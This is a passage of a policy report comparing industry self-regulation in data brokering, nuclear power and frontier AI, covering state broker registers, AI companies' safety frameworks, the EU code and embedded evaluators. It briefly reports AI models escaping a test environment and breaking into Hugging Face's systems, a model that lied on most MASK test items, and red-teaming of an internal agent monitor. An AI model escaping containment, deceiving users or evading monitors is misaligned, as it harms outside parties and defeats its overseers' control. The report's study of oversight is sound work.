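| Oregon | A business that collects and sells or licenses personal data, unless the people are its own customers, employees, investors or donors | Credit bureaus and financial institutions exempt |

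The "direct relationship" test excludes companies that sell information about their own customers. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) describes how General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers, which turned it into risk scores for car insurers. Some drivers lost their insurance or paid more for it. The test covers the two brokers but probably not General Motors. A separate FTC settlement bars General Motors from selling individual customers' data for five years.

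Because of differences in exemptions and revenue tests, the same company can also count as a data broker in one state but not another. A credit bureau that also sells marketing lists not covered by federal law would have to register in Vermont and California but probably not in Oregon. A supermarket that earns 5% of its revenue by reselling data it bought from others would be a broker in Vermont, California and Oregon but not in Texas.

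### Brokers missing from the registers

In April 2025 the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared the four states' registers. The Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* identifies 750 brokers that had registered in at least one state. Of these, 524 were missing from Texas's register, 475 from Oregon's, 309 from Vermont's and 291 from California's.

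The two groups say this does not prove anyone broke the law. A broker that sells only Texans' data doesn't have to register in California. The comparison also included firms that had registered years earlier and might since have left the business. The gaps were largest in Texas and Oregon, which have narrower definitions, but their registers were also the newest, so some brokers may not have known about them.

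Definitions explain less of the gap between Vermont and California, because the two states define data brokers similarly. California's register gained nearly 100 entries in the months after the comparison. If all of them had been among the 291 missing firms, late registration would explain about a third of California's gap. But some were probably new brokers, and other firms may still be avoiding registration. The comparison also misses brokers that never registered anywhere.

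### Compliance in California

Even registered brokers often ignore their duties. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) tested whether brokers respect Californians' right to ask a company what it knows about them. One researcher at the University of California, Irvine, went through all 543 entries in the state's register. Removing duplicates and brokers that could not be asked properly left 454 requests to analyse. The law gives companies 45 days to answer, or 90 if they ask for more time, but 195 of the 454 (43%) never answered.

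This may understate the problem, because the researchers excluded 29 brokers for faults such as dead websites and broken email addresses. Counting those as failures raises the share to 46%. But all the requests came from one person, and most of the brokers that replied said they had no information about that person. Some brokers may have found nothing and not answered, although the law still requires a reply.

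Brokers with online forms answered 72% of requests, while those that took requests by email answered 42%. This suggests that many were neglecting their inboxes rather than refusing outright. Making a request also carried a privacy risk, since six brokers asked for the researcher's full Social Security number to confirm identity, and only two of them replied.

Gueorguieva and colleagues checked compliance with a different requirement. California's Delete Act of 2023 requires brokers to publish how many requests they received of each of five kinds, such as requests to delete data or stop selling it. In August 2025, after the deadline, only 9% of the 522 registered brokers had published all five counts, and 45% had published none. Omitting a single count excludes a broker from the 9%, but even the most widely published counts appeared on only 53% of brokers' sites.

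In a sample of 250 brokers, the researchers estimated that 37% required people to prove their identity before opting out of sales or limiting the use of sensitive data, a requirement the state's rules forbid. One broker made people solve eight puzzles in a row.

A statute can therefore fail as badly as a code if nobody enforces it. Brokers had more than a year's notice of the Delete Act, but the state had brought only a handful of cases, and people generally can't sue a broker for ignoring a request. The law did let researchers measure the failure, because they could start from a public list of brokers and a fixed set of duties. The 1997 code left no comparable record, so low compliance under the law does not mean brokers behaved better under the code.

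### Deletion requests and fines in 2026

California has since made deletion requests much easier to send. On 1 January 2026 it opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where a resident can tell every registered broker to delete their data with a single request. Brokers had to start acting on the requests in August and must process new ones every 45 days. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter, reports that more than 300,000 people signed up in the first five months and that over 600 brokers are now registered. The Irvine researcher needed 79 seconds on average to submit a request, so contacting 600 brokers one at a time would take about 13 hours.

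The regulator, CalPrivacy, has also become more active, and set up a team to investigate data brokers in November 2025. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that in August 2026 the agency settled with an Iowa broker that had allegedly failed to register and had demanded unnecessary information from people opting out. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker then agreed to honour DROP requests and pay $36,400 for registering late. The payment equals the fine for 182 days at the legal rate of $200 a day.

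These fines may still be too small to deter evasion. A broker that failed to register for a year would be fined $73,000 if the regulator caught it, while registration cost $6,600 in 2025. On those figures alone, a broker saves money on average by not registering if its chance of being caught in a year is below about one in eleven. Registered brokers now also receive hundreds of thousands of deletion requests, which makes evasion more tempting.

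Some brokers that do register give false information. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a September warning to the industry, says that the $200 daily fine applies to honest mistakes as well as lies. Accuracy matters because brokers must now declare whether they sold data to the federal government, foreign adversaries or developers of generative AI, and the public has few other ways to find out.

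DROP also has a gap like the one in the 1997 code, because California privacy law does not treat public government records as personal information. A broker can therefore keep and sell those records after a deletion request. Starting in 2028, brokers will have to undergo independent audits every three years, but will have to give the results to CalPrivacy only if it asks. Under the 1997 code, audits were supposed to be annual, with a public summary.

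## What frontier AI companies have promised and what they have done

Like the data brokers in 1997, frontier AI companies made their first joint promises while a government was considering rules for them. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Companies have since made other pledges and written their own safety frameworks, and legislators have turned parts of these into legal duties. The table lists the commitments from loosest to firmest.

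| Commitment | Who has to keep it | What it asks | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 signatories | Eight broad promises, such as testing models and protecting their weights | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 signatories | Publish a safety framework with danger thresholds, and don't release a model that exceeds them | Bad publicity |
| A company's own safety framework | The company that wrote it | Whatever the company wrote, until it rewrites it | Bad publicity, or a fine where state law applies |
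| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signatories | Detailed measures on safety, copyright and transparency | The company must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act, which carries fines |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Every large frontier developer | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation in New York |

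Like a statute, the White House commitments had a scope clause. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so it did not cover a company's new model if it only matched GPT-4. The September text instead compared each new model with the company's own best one.

### What the scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits staff access to model weights. Two researchers independently answered the questions for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

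The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The worst result was for protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

A low score may mean only that a company keeps its practices private, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling such content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. All 16 companies also published what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. The study can't show which practices resulted from the commitments and which the companies already followed.

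The Seoul commitments, made to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in May 2024, are more specific. Companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Their thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories missed at least part of what they had promised to do by then.

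Four more companies have joined since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and the other six, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had published nothing.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because aviation has had decades to develop its methods. A fairer comparison may be with what competitors already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Most of the frameworks also lacked independent oversight.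 Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most let companies decide for themselves whether to pause, using phrases like "as appropriate".

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 1.

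The Index has weaknesses as a measure of compliance. The experts could weight the 37 indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct a score. Two indicators cover whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. One expert heads Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. These choices could change the order of companies with similar scores, but they hardly explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

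The newest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions and checked whether the company's own account of each revision mentioned the changes. Suppose a framework says that outside experts *will* test every model, and the next version says that they *may*. Zhu counts the change as announced if the company says it has relaxed outside testing, partly announced if it says only that it has updated its testing section, and silent if it doesn't mention testing.

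Companies did not announce 30% of the changes that affected what they had to do, and only partly announced another 34%. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and companies were less open about these than about improvements. Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding, and no second person checked Zhu's judgements. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, which raises the three-quarters figure. That figure probably excludes new commitments, so a company that dropped one promise and added two could still appear to be retreating.

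| Study | What the scorers used | What they couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Companies' own publications, without press reports or leaks | Anything a company did but did not publish |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of twelve frameworks | Whether companies follow them |
| Future of Life Institute | Public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including news reports, and survey answers from five of the nine companies | Whether the companies' statements are true |
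| Zhu | Every version of each framework that could be found, and the companies' accounts of the changes | Whether practice changed along with the text |

All four studies therefore reward companies for publishing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may lead because they are safer, because they disclose more, or both.

### Commitments that companies changed or missed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes the company's reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount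 of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky makes a serious argument that if a company must stop work whenever its tests find danger, the testers' colleagues will hope they find none, so a policy without that penalty may produce more honest tests. But the same argument would justify dropping any promise that becomes burdensome, and the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model above the thresholds did not depend on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

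Other disputes are about what a company's own words mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework appears to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet that standard. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

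The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law's minimum was "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The state attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing California's laws.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, then added that it had done further tests, which it did not publish. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, an inference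 that is plausible but unproven.

xAI's case is simpler. Its full framework appeared in August 2025, six months late, and barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, an exemption that Gallagher thinks makes little sense because coding agents act with less supervision than chatbots.

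In some cases, companies have also kept promises to their own disadvantage. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also held its Mythos model back from general release after the model proved able to find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws, and later released a version with more safeguards. These decisions are better evidence of commitment than a published framework, because a company gives up little by publishing one. The same experts who ranked Anthropic first criticised some of its other military work.

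### A reason to promise less

Once a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company has a reason to make cautious commitments in it. A promise to consider outside testing, for example, is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to have three outside groups test every model.

Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic can therefore keep ambitious promises in the voluntary document and limit what California can enforce. Zhu found that the framework comes with a list of changes, but that the three earlier versions are no longer on Anthropic's site, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

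SB 53 does require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but it doesn't require the list of every change that Zhu recommends. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects more broadly that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law still fills some gaps in companies' own policies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but SB 53 requires it to tell the state within 15 days. California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

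### How the EU code changed between drafts

The AI Act left the details of its rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice. Independent chairs drafted it in 2024 and 2025 with help from the Commission's AI Office, and nearly 400 organisations took part. Google complained in January 2025 that other groups heavily outnumbered the model developers. Google was right about the numbers, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl, found that the developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. At the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and could not speak or use a chat.

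Between the second and third drafts, the code moved towards what the companies had asked for.

| Subject | Before | Third draft | What companies had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers had to assess | A risk to consider if it is foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities | Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, to make it optional |
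| Copyright in data bought or taken from others | Carry out "due diligence" | Make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information | Google and Microsoft objected to having to prove compliance |
| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Google and Microsoft objected to the copyright measures in general |

The changes match what companies requested, and the match on discrimination is unusually close. Two competitors used identical wording, which shows that they coordinated or copied from the same source. None of the insiders Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed and quoted says that a company's request caused a particular edit.

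The chairs had a legal reason for the change on discrimination. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, older models can also produce discriminatory results. The politics had also shifted before the third draft. In February 2025, the Commission promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", and the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that EU regulation could "kill" the technology.

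Companies also had a bargaining advantage they lack when lobbying over a statute, because a voluntary code depends on their signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google hinted that it might not. One civil society participant said the code would be "a joke" without these companies, so the drafters had to concede enough to get them to sign.

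The final code appeared in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused despite the concessions, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position. Four of the nine companies in the Index therefore accepted the rules on copyright, the subject industry groups had fought over hardest.

The final text is still more demanding than the earlier voluntary commitments. Developers of the most powerful models must use qualified independent evaluators, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days depending on their severity, and give the AI Office each update to their safety framework. The last requirement covers disclosure to the regulator, not to the public. Mistral, for example, has published no framework, and outsiders can't tell whether it has given one to the AI Office.

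### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models through the same kind of access that customers have. These tests reveal little about how a company supervises the AI agents it uses for its own work. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents as employees do. Regulators already place inspectors on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

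*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved or directly see all the relevant data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

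The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to host more embedded assessments, on an ongoing basis in Anthropic's case, and both companies acted on the promise within months. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

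Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a way to take unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body. An evaluator should also disclose whether a redaction affects its conclusions. The right to redact matters most when a finding is both confidential and embarrassing, such as a flaw in monitoring that an attacker could exploit. Even with these safeguards, voluntary access gives outsiders no right to enter a company that refuses. Illinois law requires yearly audits, but the company chooses and hires the auditor.

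### Joint limits and antitrust law

Many safety promises now depend on competitors making them too. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had each said they would support slowing or pausing development under some conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such offer depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and none specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

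The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

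Jared Kaplan replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that companies would shift to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. Statutory thresholds based on computing power have the same weakness. Kaplan and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts.

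Any agreement on limits also raises an antitrust problem. If three companies that each planned to release a better model in January agreed to wait until July, their subscribers would pay for the older model for six more months, which is the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

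In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claim the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement, and publicly expressing similar opinions is weak evidence of one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint commitments, whatever its outcome.

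Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption broad enough to cover a pause could also protect agreements on prices or release dates that have little to do with safety.

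Sharing information carries less antitrust risk for companies than agreeing to limit output. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The association said in February 2026 that members had done so, but it did not specify which companies had shared information or what they had shared. Commitments that each company makes separately, such as giving evaluators access, mostly avoid the antitrust problem, as do limits that a legislature imposes on all of them.

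## Whether the older codes predict how frontier AI will govern itself

The records of the chemical, advertising and data-broker codes suggest a pessimistic forecast for frontier AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Codes without penalties and outside checks mostly failed to reduce the harm they addressed.
2. Frontier AI companies' commitments also lack penalties and outside checks.
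3. AI does not differ from the older industries in any way that would spoil the comparison.
4. Therefore the commitments will change how AI companies look more than how they behave.

Each premise is only partly true.

### Whether unenforced codes failed

Responsible Care's members cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and few people used the advertising industry's opt-outs. The 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes two more failures. From 2004 the US financial-markets regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had underestimated the danger of falling house prices. Electric utilities also adopted a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash, and the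 Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

People remember these cases because they ended badly, and a code that prevents an accident leaves no accident to investigate. Suppose that 20 of 40 codes worked, and that researchers studied 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. They would have written about 16 failures and 4 successes, so codes would seem to fail 80% of the time when the true rate was 50%.

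Two of the better results also count against a blanket verdict on industry codes. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in the years before it had independent auditors, and the National Advertising Division gets most advertisers to follow its decisions. The division can refer companies to a federal regulator, and competitors watch for violations, so its record doesn't contradict the premise. But it shows that an industry can write a code that works.

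The usual remedy for a weak code is to add outside auditors, but the record is discouraging. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code added them in 2005, and two studies found no effect on emissions or accidents. The data brokers' code had yearly outside reviews but lasted less than four years. The chemical auditors checked whether a company had a management system, whereas a competitor who complains to the National Advertising Division objects to the advertisement itself.

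The evidence better supports a narrower premise, that codes without strong enforcement rarely get companies to do things that cost them money. That is still bad news for AI, because companies' most important promises there, such as delaying a dangerous model, are expensive to keep.

### The codes side by side

The table compares the codes on authorship, coverage, checks, penalties, data and legal threat. It includes the American nuclear operators' institute, which is the best case for self-regulation.

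| Code | Who wrote it, and for whom | Who checks | Penalty | Outside data | Law behind it | Did it reduce the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Trade association, for its members | Members, and later other members | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Toxic releases and accidents | Growing regulation | Accidents probably, pollution no |
| Responsible Care, since 2005 | Same | Independent auditors | Expulsion | Same | Law already required most of it | No extra effect found |
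| Online tracking codes | Advertising networks, for their members | Their associations | Weak, since members could leave | Researchers could test websites | Threat of a federal law that never came | Hardly |
| American children's food pledge | Food companies, for those that sign | The scheme itself | Seldom needed, since companies complied | Television ratings | No federal limits on advertising these foods | Partly |
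| National Advertising Division | Advertising industry, for national advertisers | Mostly competitors | Referral to a federal regulator | Advertisements are public | Existing ban on deception | Yes, in the cases it hears |
| Data brokers' code | Fourteen companies, for themselves | Outside reviewers | Loss of data supply | Almost none | Threat of a law, then a partial law | Unknown |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Utilities, for every US operator | Its own staff and other plants' employees | Poor grades, dearer insurance, suspension | The regulator's shutdown records | Federal licences and inspectors | Probably |
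| Frontier AI commitments | Each company for itself, or companies with governments | Company staff and invited evaluators | Bad publicity, and modest fines in some states | Very little | State laws and the EU's AI Act | Too early to tell |

In 2023 no law backed the AI commitments and there were no evaluators inside the companies, so the second premise was close to true. It is less true now, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework and two companies have let in outside evaluators. But the fine is small, and the companies still write the frameworks and choose the evaluators.

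### Few companies, high stakes and little data

AI differs from the older industries in several ways that favour self-regulation, including its small number of companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. In a small group, each company has more to lose if the joint effort collapses. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that a critical number of firms can keep a code going even though others benefit without contributing.

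Most people couldn't tell one chemical company from another, but many can name the company behind their chatbot. An AI company that behaves better than its competitors therefore has some chance of getting credit for it.

AI companies also share a stake in avoiding disaster, since a catastrophe caused by one would probably bring strict rules for all of them. Their leaders say the worst outcomes could harm everyone, a claim advertising networks did not make about cookies. However, a company that expects a competitor to build the dangerous system anyway may decide that its own restraint would achieve nothing. Anthropic gave a version of this reason when it dropped its promise to pause.

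Staff also have unusual power, because skilled researchers are scarce and competitors would hire them at once. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless its board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. But the board was supposed to restrain the company, so staff pressure doesn't reliably favour caution.

Two differences make AI a harder case than chemicals. AI companies compete to release better models every few months, so a company that delays a release can lose customers at once. Researchers could check Responsible Care against public data on factories' toxic releases, but nobody publishes comparable yearly figures on how often AI models deceive their users, escape monitoring or help with attacks. Outsiders therefore might not find out if AI commitments were failing.

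### How the nuclear operators' institute works

The forecast depends heavily on which industries one compares AI with. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on aviation and nuclear power and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that voluntary schemes can serve an important function in governing frontier AI.

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and by the end of 1980 every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO now has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from the industry, and a budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues. These figures are from a chapter INPO wrote for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*,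 published in May 2026.

INPO or its international counterpart visits each plant about every two years. In 2011, the oil spill commission described a full inspection, in which about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from utilities, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how staff learned from mistakes.

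INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees INPO's evaluations and charges better-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever had. Utilities also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety because the Price-Anderson Act requires each to help pay for a major accident at another utility's plant, as Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance for AI.

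INPO's final threat is to involve the federal regulator, the NRC. If INPO finds that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first tells the utility to report the violation. If the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it. INPO's best-known case began in December 1984, when its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and more sternly worded letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

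### Whether INPO made plants safer

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) estimates how likely a running reactor was to shut down unexpectedly, using data from 47 American nuclear plants from 1976 to 1991. Such shutdowns raise the risk of a serious accident because they usually begin with a fault and put great stress on the equipment. The estimate accounts for the time since the last refuelling, which is when most major repairs happen.

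Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. The worst plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest. Chance is a poor explanation, because the best plants would then have got worse, and they generally didn't. The trend also continued, and the NRC's count of unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from over 500 in 1985 to about 50 in fiscal year 2007.

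It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also added inspections after Three Mile Island, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years. David and colleagues say they can't determine from their results how much the reforms contributed overall, and they don't try to separate INPO's share. Peach Bottom's two reactors show no significant improvement, although the last period studied begins before the executives left.

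Unexpected shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of danger. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's undamaged reactor had the lowest measured risk of all 47, although it had the same valve flaw that helped cause the meltdown in the neighboring reactor. Likewise, an AI model could do very well on every test its company runs and still be dangerous.

The main reason for caution about applying INPO's record to AI is that safety paid for itself in nuclear power. A reactor that shuts down earns nothing, and the utility has to buy electricity elsewhere. David and colleagues estimate that the 27 plants that improved together saved $48 million a year on replacement power. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a typical plant's output rose from 63% of capacity in the 1980s to 91% about 30 years after INPO began. INPO therefore had little need to make members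 give up money. Its record probably has more in common with Responsible Care's success in reducing accidents than with a promise to hold back a profitable AI model.

INPO also keeps its reports confidential. This may make plants franker, but the public has to trust the institute. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that in 1993 Public Citizen compared leaked INPO reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the regulator had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed. AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can publish their findings, subject to redactions. But they don't issue grades that affect a company's insurance, and they have no regulator behind them that is ready to close a company down.

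### What AI lacks

*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), a talk by James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), gives four reasons other industries can't copy INPO: one accident changed the whole nuclear industry, its regional utilities competed little, their technology was nearly identical, and they had no trade secrets. Frontier AI has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and its companies compete worldwide and guard their methods closely. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models led to more outside evaluation within months, however, so smaller shocks may have some effect.

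Some of the causes Ellis lists may be results. The oil spill commission notes that before 1979 each utility behaved like an "island unto itself", so the industry's cooperative habits came partly from INPO. An accident might similarly lead AI companies to cooperate.

Nuclear start-ups are a better comparison for AI companies than the old utilities are, because they have private investors and their own reactor designs, and they are much less keen on INPO. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. Oklo, a start-up with support from Sam Altman, hoped to join within the year. INPO's head of industry strategy told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that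 developers want to protect their intellectual property and that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements for them. If INPO struggles to recruit these companies after four decades of good results, a new AI body would probably struggle more.

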